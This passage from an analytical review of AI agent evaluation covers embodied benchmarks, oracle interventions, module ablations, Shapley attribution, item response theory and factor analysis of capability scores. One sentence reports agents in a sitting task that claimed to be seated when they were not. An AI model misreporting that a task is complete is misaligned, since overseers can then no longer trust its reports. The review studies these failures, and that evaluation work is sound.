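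The separate scores also don't measure how errors pass from one module to the next. When GPT-4o had to find subgoals for its own version of the goal instead of the correct one, its success rate fell from 48% to 38%. But writing a single plan in advance is a harder test than most agents face, since they can usually react to obstacles such as a closed door. Letting GPT-4o revise its plan after feedback raised its success rate at action sequencing from 47% to 59%.

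### Facts that the instruction leaves out

*GroundAct* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark built around unstated preconditions. In one example, an agent has to clear a workbench that holds a mug, a 50-kilogram cable spool and a coffee stain. The mug is easy to move, but the spool is too heavy for one agent to move without a partner. The stain requires a cloth, and the "clean" action is available only while an agent is holding it.

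The benchmark has 1,500 scenarios and 16,592 tasks, all in text. The study tested 15 models, including some from 2026, three of which have 8 billion parameters or fewer and did poorly throughout. These are the success rates of the other 12:

| Type of task | Example | Range for 12 models | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct command | Place this cup on that table | 85–97% | 95% |
| Explicit collaboration | Two named agents open a heavy cabinet | 56–93% | 93% |
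| Tool use | Clean the table | 56–90% | 90% |
| Attribute reasoning | Move the heaviest cup | 42–78% | 56% |
| Implicit collaboration | Move the dining table, which is too heavy for one agent | 63–93% | 91% |
| Compound reasoning | Clean the heaviest table | 54–79% | 79% |
| Compound collaboration | Cooperatively repair the television | 29–53% | 53% |

Wang and colleagues summarise this as 85–96% success when the instruction specifies the action and 29–53% when feasibility depends on unstated facts about the scene. This contrast is too strong, because the lower range covers only compound collaboration. Tool use and implicit collaboration also depend on unstated facts, and Claude Opus 4.6 succeeds on about 90% of the tasks in each category, so an unstated precondition alone is not enough to make a strong model fail. Among the simpler tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 is weakest at comparing objects,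 and its lowest score is on tasks that combine several demands.

Agents normally have to explore to find objects and learn their properties. In another test, the researchers gave models the complete environment graph, which lists every object with its properties and location. Qwen2.5-72B's success rate on tool use rose from 56.4% to 84.0%, presumably because it no longer had to search for the tool. But its success rate on implicit collaboration fell from 65.4% to 42.5%, and DeepSeek-V3's fell from 63% to 54%. The researchers attribute these drops to irrelevant properties in the full graph, which make it harder to see whether a task needs a partner. The longer input could also have reduced accuracy.

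This result affects how to interpret tests of comprehension that supply an agent with perfect information. An agent that improves probably had trouble finding the facts, but if it doesn't improve, it may have had trouble using them, or the extra information may have created a new problem.

### Adding sight and movement

*EmbodiedBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 1,128 tasks in four visual simulators. Two accept high-level commands such as "find an apple". A third, for navigation, accepts small movements and turns. In the fourth, for manipulation, the agent sets seven numbers for a robot arm: three for position, three for angle and one to open or close the gripper. The researchers also ran GPT-4o without images to see how much it relied on them.

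| Simulator | Commands | Best success rate | GPT-4o with images | GPT-4o without images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EB-ALFRED | High-level | 64.0% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 56.3% | 58.0% |
| EB-Habitat | High-level | 68.0% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 59.0% | 56.0% |
| EB-Navigation | Low-level | 57.7% (GPT-4o) | 57.7% | 17.4% |
| EB-Manipulation | Low-level | 28.9% (GPT-4o) | 28.9% | 16.2% |

A visual simulator doesn't necessarily test vision. GPT-4o did about as well without images on the high-level tasks, where it received text feedback on whether each action had worked and possible reasons for failure. Its performance on navigation depended heavily on images. In the manipulation tasks, it also received the positions of objects as text, which probably explains how it could complete any of them without images.

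Yang and colleagues sorted 110 of GPT-4o's failures by cause. Perception errors accounted for 4% in EB-ALFRED and 33% in EB-Manipulation. Planning errors were the largest group in both, at 55% and 44%. In the manipulation tasks, however, "planning" errors included putting the gripper in slightly the wrong place, which would count as a failure of embodied action in Xi and colleagues' list.

### Planning and control in 2026

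The gap between deciding what to do and physically doing it remains in the newest models, but its size varies a lot. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?*, tested ten models on 157 planning tasks and 182 manipulation tasks. These are six of them:

| Model | Planning | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Astra | 80.3% | 41.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 70.1% | 44.0% |
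| Fable | 63.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48.4% | 47.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 31.2% | 20.9% |
| Qwen-397B | 19.1% | 9.9% |

Opus 5.5 completed 50 fewer planning tasks than Astra but 11 more manipulation tasks. Its lead in manipulation is fragile because each model attempted each task only once and 50 of the tasks came from one source that suited it. Weighting all 13 sources equally puts Gemini 4 Argon ahead of Opus 5.5, 47.4% to 44.5%. On 40 household tasks from ALFRED and ALFWorld, Gemini 4 Argon completed 30 and Astra 29, while the three open-weight models each completed between four and eight.

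Some failures came from small differences between what an agent did and what the simulator required. DeepSeek cleaned a bar of soap and put it in "Bathtub" when the goal was "BathtubBasin", so it met only one of three conditions. Gemini 3.8 Flash made the same mistake but then moved the soap and passed. A person would probably accept either place, so this failure is partly due to the simulator's naming. A clearer case is a task that requires sitting on a couch. Two agents walked up to it, issued the "sit" command, reported that they were seated and stopped, but neither was. None of the ten models completed any of the eight sitting tasks.

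Agents also often do worse on the later goals in a long sequence. In one set of tasks, a robot arm has to achieve five goals in a row. Astra, Opus 5.5 and Fable each reached the first goal in seven or eight of ten attempts. Astra reached the third goal in seven attempts, Opus 5.5 in four and Fable in none. An agent that drops a block has to fetch it again before stacking it, which uses up turns it needs later.

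The way an agent expresses its commands also affects its success rate. In *Embo-Harness* (2026), a model succeeded 20% of the time when it set the robot's joints directly and 40% of the time when it wrote out several frames of movement at once.

### What goes wrong when an agent moves a robot

Du, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRoboCritic*, examined individual actions by GPT-6 Astra, which controlled robots with low-level commands on 12 benchmarks. It had no training on the specific tasks. The agent stated what it intended before each action, and a second copy of the model judged from camera images whether the action achieved that intention. Here are six of the benchmarks:

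| Benchmark | Runs | Successful runs | Actions that achieved their intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-MAX | 64 | 98% | 50% |
| Meta-World+ | 50 | 98% | 81% |
| RoboTwin 2.0 | 47 | 91% | 72% |
| OpenViTac | 130 | 80% | 91% |
| RoboDojo | 2,100 | 22% | 77% |
| StationeryBench | 100 | 7% | 58% |

StationeryBench appears to be the benchmark that uses a real two-armed robot, for desk tasks. Its 7% result is a reason not to treat the simulated results as forecasts for real robots, but the tasks also differ, so the gap between the real and simulated results doesn't measure the effect of real hardware.

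The last two columns hardly go together. On LIBERO-MAX, only half the actions achieved their intention, yet nearly every run succeeded. Some of the other actions were partial movements rather than failures, and the agent could often try again. Across all 12 benchmarks, about half of the successful runs included at least one failed action. Whether the agent recovered depended on what had gone wrong:

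| Type of failure | Example | Recovered by the end of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete motion | The gripper doesn't open fully | 68% |
| Grasp | The bowl stays on the table when the arm lifts | 64% |
| Interference | The forearm knocks over a nearby stack | 59% |
| Alignment | The plug ends up beside the socket | 36% |
| Effect | A scraper touches its target but changes nothing | 30% |

Grasping failed most often. In three out of five grasping failures, the problem arose as the gripper closed, often because it was slightly too high or too far to one side. Because 82% of the failures in the recovery analysis came from RoboDojo, the percentages mostly describe that benchmark.

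The paper also reports that only 0.2% of failed actions involved the wrong object, order or category. This figure doesn't justify the paper's conclusion that the agent reliably understands the scene, because the critic compares each action with the agent's own stated intention. An agent that means to press key 7 and presses it is counted as correct, even if the task calls for key 3. A quarter of the runs without any failed action still failed as a whole, and in some of those the agent may have carried out the wrong intention perfectly.

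The critic also makes mistakes. Its verdict on whether an action succeeded matched the human label 79% of the time (κ = 0.50). Agreement rose above 90% after the annotators rechecked the cases where the critic had disagreed with them. They didn't recheck the cases where it had agreed, so the higher figure probably overstates the critic's accuracy.

### Do computers and robots call for the same capabilities?

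Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in their survey *Multimodal Embodied Agents* that computer use and robot use share five functions: perceiving the current state, anticipating the effects of actions, planning, acting and verifying the result. An airline agent and a kitchen robot both have to do all five. They add that the physical world differs in that the agent sees only part of the scene, can't simulate it well, can't always undo its actions, has to keep up with events and may be unable to confirm the outcome.

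The survey defines each function on the shared list by its role, not by how a system performs it, so almost anything that pursues a goal would fit. This makes the list hard to dispute and useful for comparing tests, but it doesn't show that an agent that perceives and acts well on a computer will also do so with a robot.

There is some evidence that general models' abilities carry over to controlling robots. GPT-6 Astra, for example, can control robot arms without training on the particular tasks. In *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026), a general model that told an arm where to move succeeded in 92.1% of runs on tasks that require memory. People had scored 90.5%, but they used an interface with ready-made skills, so the comparison doesn't show that the model controls an arm better than a person could.

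Computer agents and robots make quite different errors, however. In Artificial Analysis' office tasks, the strongest agents mostly went wrong by misreading the screen. With robots, GPT-6 Astra usually reached for the object it intended but failed to grip it. A computer agent can often get an exact value from a file or database, while a robot has to judge distances from images, and an error of a few millimetres can ruin a grasp.

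Timing and recovery differ less clearly between embodied and digital tasks. One of the memory tasks required the model to press a button as a moving cube arrived, and it sometimes pressed too late. GPT-5 also missed deadlines on Gaia2's simulated phone. A sent email can be as hard to undo as a spill in a kitchen, but an evaluator can restore a simulated inbox in seconds and has to clean a real kitchen before the next test.

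Existing tests rarely measure the functions that these differences make most important. Chen and colleagues reviewed 64 benchmarks and found that only five explicitly assess anticipation and three assess verification. On most of the others, an agent that never finds the couch and one that wrongly believes it is sitting on the couch get the same score.

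## Whether capability scores explain task success

Xi and colleagues propose attributing an agent's successes and failures to its capabilities. To do this, an evaluator needs a score for each capability, but also has to know how the capabilities combine and whether improving one of them would change the result.

### Multiplying the capabilities together

The simplest way to predict task success from capability scores is to multiply them. If a task needs comprehension, reasoning, planning and tool use, and an agent gets each right 90% of the time, its chance of success is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. Like the earlier formula for steps, this assumes that failures are independent and that the agent doesn't recover from them. It also assumes that the task needs all four capabilities and that none can substitute for another.

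If failures are not independent, an agent that scores 90% on each of four capabilities could have any success rate from 60% to 90%. The rate is 90% if all the failures fall on the same tenth of the tasks, and 60% if no two fall on the same task. Failures often fall on the same tasks, because a hard task strains several capabilities at once. Recovering from errors also raises the rate: an agent that notices and repairs half of its errors has an effective 95% on each capability and, if the remaining failures are independent, succeeds 81% of the time.

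Substitution is harder to put into a formula, because whether one capability can make up for another depends on the task. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues give two examples from human life in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026). Someone who tends to forget future commitments can compensate with structured planning, but excellent spatial reasoning won't help a driver who can't remember how to operate the car. Similarly, an AI agent that plans badly may still finish a task by trial and error if it can undo its mistakes, so planning scores should be less predictive of success on such tasks than on tasks with irreversible steps.

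Even where the product model holds, the gain from improving several capabilities together is not the sum of the gains from improving each one alone. Perfecting one of the four capabilities raises success from 66% to 73%, a gain of 7 points. Perfecting all four raises it to 100%, a gain of 34 points, which is more than the 28 points that four separate gains of 7 would total.

### Repairing one part at a time

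An oracle intervention tests a capability's importance by replacing one part of the agent's work with a correct answer. Suppose an agent succeeds on 30% of its tasks. With a perfect plan it succeeds on 50%, with perfect perception on 45%, and with both on 80%. The separate gains are 20 and 15 points, but the joint gain is 50, which exceeds their sum by 15. The credit that planning receives therefore depends on which repair comes first:

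| Order of repair | Gain from planning | Gain from perception |
|---|---|---|
| Planning first | 20 | 30 |
| Perception first | 35 | 15 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 27.5 | 22.5 |

The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain, averages each part's contribution over all possible orders of adding the parts. The two averages add up to the full 50 points.

The product model accounts for 10 of the extra 15 points without any special explanation. A perfect plan multiplies success by 50/30 and perfect perception multiplies it by 45/30, so the product model predicts 75% with both, compared with 65% from adding the separate gains.

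If a repair never makes a successful run fail, and no failed task could be fixed by better planning alone and also by better perception alone, then out of 100 tasks, 20 need only better planning, 15 need only better perception, and 15 need both. The Shapley value splits the last 15 equally, which credits planning with 27.5 points. But improving only one of the two would rescue none of those 15 tasks, so a developer who can improve only planning should expect to gain at most 20 points.

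In *ORACLE-SWE*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran interventions of this kind on coding agents by putting correct information in the agents' instructions and telling them to trust it. Without this information, the success rate on bug fixes was 23.2%.

| Correct information supplied | Capability the paper links to it | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Tests that show whether the bug is fixed | Task understanding | 44.1 |
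| Code that runs before and after the place to edit | Reasoning about code relations | 16.6 |
| Functions that the fix should use | Knowledge retrieval | 14.5 |
| Place to edit | Finding the target | 13.9 |
| Tests that show whether existing features still work | Safety-aware editing | 6.0 |

The gains add up to 95 points, although success could rise by only 77. The sum is larger because different pieces of information would each have turned the same failure into a success, so some tasks are counted more than once. With all five pieces, agents succeeded at least 97% of the time in each of the four pairings of model and benchmark.

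The value of one piece of information also depends on what else the agent has. On one set of Python tasks, giving the agent the place to edit instead of the tests of existing features raised success by 23 points when it also had the tests for the bug. The same swap added only 2 points when the agent had the surrounding code, which already gives a good idea of where to edit. With an older model and benchmark, the swap raised success by 3 to 6 points in both cases.

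The 44 points in the first row may not all reflect poor understanding, because the correct tests also reveal requirements missing from the task descriptions. When Li and colleagues replaced the tests with a written summary of the requirements, the contribution fell by only 4%, but the summary also reveals those missing requirements. Tests that a stronger model wrote without seeing the correct ones are better evidence. They raised a weaker model's success by 19 to 28 points, more than any other kind of information from the stronger model.

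Correct information can also hurt performance. Wang and colleagues found that a complete environment graph made some models worse at recognising that a task needed a partner.

### Removing a module from a harness

In *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?*, Favreau, Lo and colleagues (2026) ran an ablation study, removing parts of a system that operates Android phones to see how its performance changed. The system's five language-model components plan, track subgoals, read the state of the phone, decide what to do and issue the commands. Other mechanisms check typed text, detect loops and verify the goal. The researchers ran each version twice on 90 tasks from AndroidWorld, a benchmark of work in ordinary phone apps, and on 62 short tasks from a second benchmark.

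| Version | AndroidWorld | Short tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 79.4% | 70.2% |
| One agent instead of five components, other mechanisms kept | 53.3% | 78.2% |
| One agent, no other mechanisms | 41.7% | 50.0% |

Removing the division of work lowered the AndroidWorld score by 26.1 points (95% confidence interval 16.7 to 35.6). On the short tasks, the version without it scored about 8 points higher, but not significantly so in statistical terms. The short tasks use simple web widgets instead of full apps, so length may not be the only reason the results differ.

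Removing any one of six other mechanisms changed the success rate by at most 3.3 points, which could be chance. Yet together the mechanisms added 11.7 points to a single agent's success rate. They may catch some of the same errors, in which case removing only one would have little effect. Testing them by removing one at a time would then make each look unimportant.

The single agent lost a way of organising the work in which each component sees only the information it needs. It still ran a language model that could make plans in its own reasoning, so the 26 points should not be attributed to planning ability.

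Another experiment in the study separates modules from abilities more clearly. The system succeeded on 78.9% of tasks with a strong model in all five components, and on 79.4% when a much weaker model ran four of them, including the planner, and the strong model ran only the component that decides. When the deciding component also ran the weaker model, success fell to 10.0%. The strength of the planner's model therefore made no measurable difference on these tasks, perhaps because the deciding component can make up for a poor plan. The drop to 10.0% doesn't show which capability was missing, because the weaker model is probably worse at reading the screen, reasoning and choosing actions.

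Someone reading the failed runs would not have predicted these results. Two language models and an author classified the 105 failures of the simplest version and attributed only 12 to poor context management, the weakness that dividing the work is supposed to fix. Favreau and colleagues later improved the system until it succeeded in 98% of runs, but did not repeat the ablations on the final version.

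Some papers use "module" and "capability" interchangeably. *Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025) describes its planning, reasoning, action and reflection modules as "fundamental capabilities". *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) shows why the difference matters. It tested all 32 combinations of five modules with a small model and calculated exact Shapley values. On questions that require combining several documents, the tool module had a value of 17.7 points and the planning module −2.9. On school mathematics, the planning module had a value of −5.7, and the agent with all five modules scored 24%, while the one with only tools, reasoning and reflection scored 43%. A negative value means that adding the module lowered this model's score on average, not that the model would do better if it were worse at planning.

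### Estimating ability from many results

Interventions are expensive, so researchers also try to infer abilities from existing results. Item response theory, which test designers developed for school exams, gives each agent an ability θ and each task a difficulty β. In its simplest version, the Rasch model, the chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

An agent succeeds half the time when its ability equals the task's difficulty, and 73% of the time when its ability is one point higher. Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis of time horizons also estimated difficulty from the agents' results.

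*CWE-bench* (2026) fitted the Rasch model to agents that had each attempted 250 security tasks four times. The model's ability estimates ranked the agents in the same order as their success rates. The model added a common scale for agents and tasks, which showed that the strongest agent had a less than even chance of solving 66 of the tasks but did not show what made those tasks hard.

Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, fitted the same model to 497 agents on 17 benchmarks. With a single ability value for each agent, the model reached an AUC of 0.937 on the results used to fit it. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher predicted probability of success than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

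The AUC makes the evidence that one ability is enough look stronger than it is. Giving every task the same difficulty still produced 0.715, simply because some agents are better than others. Giving every task its benchmark's average difficulty produced 0.806, although this doesn't separate easy tasks from hard ones within a benchmark. Krsteski and Meyer also warn that a task's estimated difficulty can reflect an overly strict grader or a task that is impossible.

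*Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) treats an agent's ability as the sum of one number for the model and one for the harness. For new pairings of a previously seen model and a previously seen harness, its predictions of task success reached an AUC of 0.92 to 0.93, compared with 0.84 to 0.85 for predictions from each task's average success rate.

Adding a model's ability to its harness's ability implies that a good harness helps every model equally. But in ShellBench, GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 in one harness and lost to it in another, which no such sum can reproduce. Ge and colleagues expect their assumption to become less reliable as companies train models together with their own harnesses.

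A statistical model with a single ability score can show that an agent is weak, but not which skills it is weak in. Researchers can add more abilities to the model and check whether the fit improves. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) did this for a set of planning problems and reported two distinct planning abilities, so even "planning" may be too broad to measure with one score.

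### Rating tasks by what they demand

ADeLe, short for "AI Evaluation with Demand Levels", instead starts by rating what tasks demand. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) sets out 18 scales for demands such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science and understanding other minds. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 and above. A language model used these scales to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and the researchers then tested 15 models on those questions.

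A model's ability on a scale is the demand level at which it succeeds half the time. To keep other demands from distorting this measure, the researchers calculate success at level 3, for example, using only questions on which no other demand exceeds 3. They can then compare the model's ability profile with the demands of a new question. If a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, they predict failure and attribute it to the second ability, which is two levels too low.

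For their main predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate program for each model to predict success from a question's demands. These are the average AUCs, with stronger models counting for more:

| Questions to predict | AUC |
|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 |
| Questions from new tasks | 0.81 |
| Questions from new benchmarks | 0.75 |

A language model trained on the text of the questions predicted success on familiar tasks as well as the demand levels did, but it did worse on new tasks (0.79). The demand levels therefore capture something that carries over to new tasks. But they include features that aren't capabilities, such as how unusual a question is, how much material it contains and how easy its answer is to guess, so good predictions don't confirm that the ability profile is the correct explanation.

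The study appeared in *Nature* in April 2026, according to AlphaGalileo's *ADeLe predicts the success of AI*. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the research, gives a prediction accuracy of about 88% for models such as GPT-4o. The 2025 version of the paper reports an AUC of 0.88 for GPT-4o, so the 88% may be the AUC mislabeled as accuracy. GPT-4o answered 71% of the questions correctly, so predicting success every time would be 71% accurate.

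ADeLe's evidence comes mostly from questions and answers. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that few of their tasks require interaction or adaptation, and Microsoft says only that the approach could be extended to embodied systems. The closest test on agents comes from Ge and colleagues, who had a language model rate coding tasks on 15 features, including how much specialist knowledge a task needs and how easily someone can verify the result. Predictions based on these ratings had AUCs of 0.74 to 0.84 on new tasks from a familiar benchmark, and 0.70 and 0.74 on two entirely new benchmarks. A model that had the agents' results on those same tasks reached 0.91.

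Prunty and colleagues adapted ADeLe to workplace tasks. They asked 410 employees which abilities their work requires and estimated the abilities of six AI systems from about 19,500 benchmark questions. They began with 18 abilities but dropped two because the models used to rate the questions gave conflicting ratings for them. They then merged the other 16 into eight because hard questions tend to require many abilities at once, which makes the abilities difficult to tell apart.

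They also had to choose how to combine abilities, and this choice can greatly change the prediction for the same agent and task. Suppose an agent is 2 points above a task's demand on one ability and 2 points below on another. If strengths fully offset weaknesses, the average difference is 0 and the chance of success is 50%. If only the weakest ability counts, the chance is 12%. Their formula has a setting that moves between these extremes, and one intermediate value gives 21%.

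### One general ability or several

If one general ability explained most results, a low planning score would mainly indicate that a model is weak overall. Researchers can test this with factor analysis, which checks whether a few hidden quantities could explain why scores on different benchmarks rise and fall together.

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed 96 model configurations on 12 benchmarks. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, and the leading component accounted for 79.4% of the variation in scores. Four benchmarks of paid or agentic work, including Terminal-Bench, did not form a separate factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation across 156 models and 10 benchmarks. Both studies took their scores from Artificial Analysis, so their results are not fully independent.

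A shared factor does not necessarily reflect a shared ability. Among children aged 5 to 15, height and vocabulary rise together because both increase with age. Newer models also tend to be better at many things, for many reasons. In Zhu's data, release date alone accounted for half of the variation in the leading factor. Removing the effect of release date lowered that factor's share of the common variation from 74.5% to about 60%.

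Zhu also found that several factors predicted the scores on a left-out benchmark better than one factor did, but the improvement was modest, and one factor predicted better with another kind of prediction method. Other studies disagree about the number of factors. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes one study that found a single general ability and another that found three related abilities: comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found only positive correlations between tests, but the correlation between a coding test and a hard knowledge test was just 0.04. Some of its correlations may be based on as few as five models.

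Comparing models with similar overall success rates is more useful for this question than comparing a mixture of old and new models. In GroundAct, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 had almost the same overall success rate (74.7% and 73.9%). GPT-4o did better on tasks that required comparing objects, succeeding on 77.8% of them compared with 41.9% for DeepSeek-R1, but did worse on the hardest collaborative tasks, with 32.0% compared with 48.5%. A single general ability can't explain why each model did better on a different type of task. The evidence is consistent with a large general factor plus narrower strengths and weaknesses.

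Models that plan well tend to be good at everything else too, so their higher success rate does not by itself show that planning drives success. Comparing models of similar general ability gives better evidence, and changing only the plan is better still.

### Profiles or tests of the intended work

Prunty and colleagues use the high jump to argue for profiles. If we know only that an athlete has cleared 85% of her jumps, we can't tell much about whether she can clear three metres, but if her limit is two metres, we know she can't. They would often prefer a weaker system that fails in a predictable pattern to a stronger one that fails unpredictably, because a company can then send the difficult cases to people. A description of what a job demands also stays useful longer than a test result, since jobs change more slowly than models.

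The opposing view is that only complete tasks from the intended work can reliably show how well an agent will do it. Testing abilities separately leaves out how they interact, how the harness affects them and whether the agent recovers from errors. General benchmarks may not cover the intended work either. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) compared 43 agent benchmarks with more than 1,000 occupations and found the benchmarks concentrated in computing and mathematics. Epoch AI found a gap on its own work between two models with about the same benchmark results, which is a good argument for testing agents on one's own tasks.

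Whole-task results may not carry over to a new harness. On one set of web tasks, Ndzomga found that using a shortened test to predict agents' scores in an unfamiliar harness was less accurate than guessing the average score for every agent. A pilot also costs money each time the model changes, and the developer can't tell from a failed one what to fix.

The evidence favours predicting an agent's success on a particular job by running it on that job. Ge and colleagues obtained an AUC of 0.91 with results from the same tasks, but only 0.70 to 0.74 from descriptions alone. Capability profiles are more useful before any such results exist. An airline with hundreds of kinds of request could use a profile to choose which to pilot first. Prunty and colleagues recommend their scores for that purpose, but not as a replacement for the pilot.
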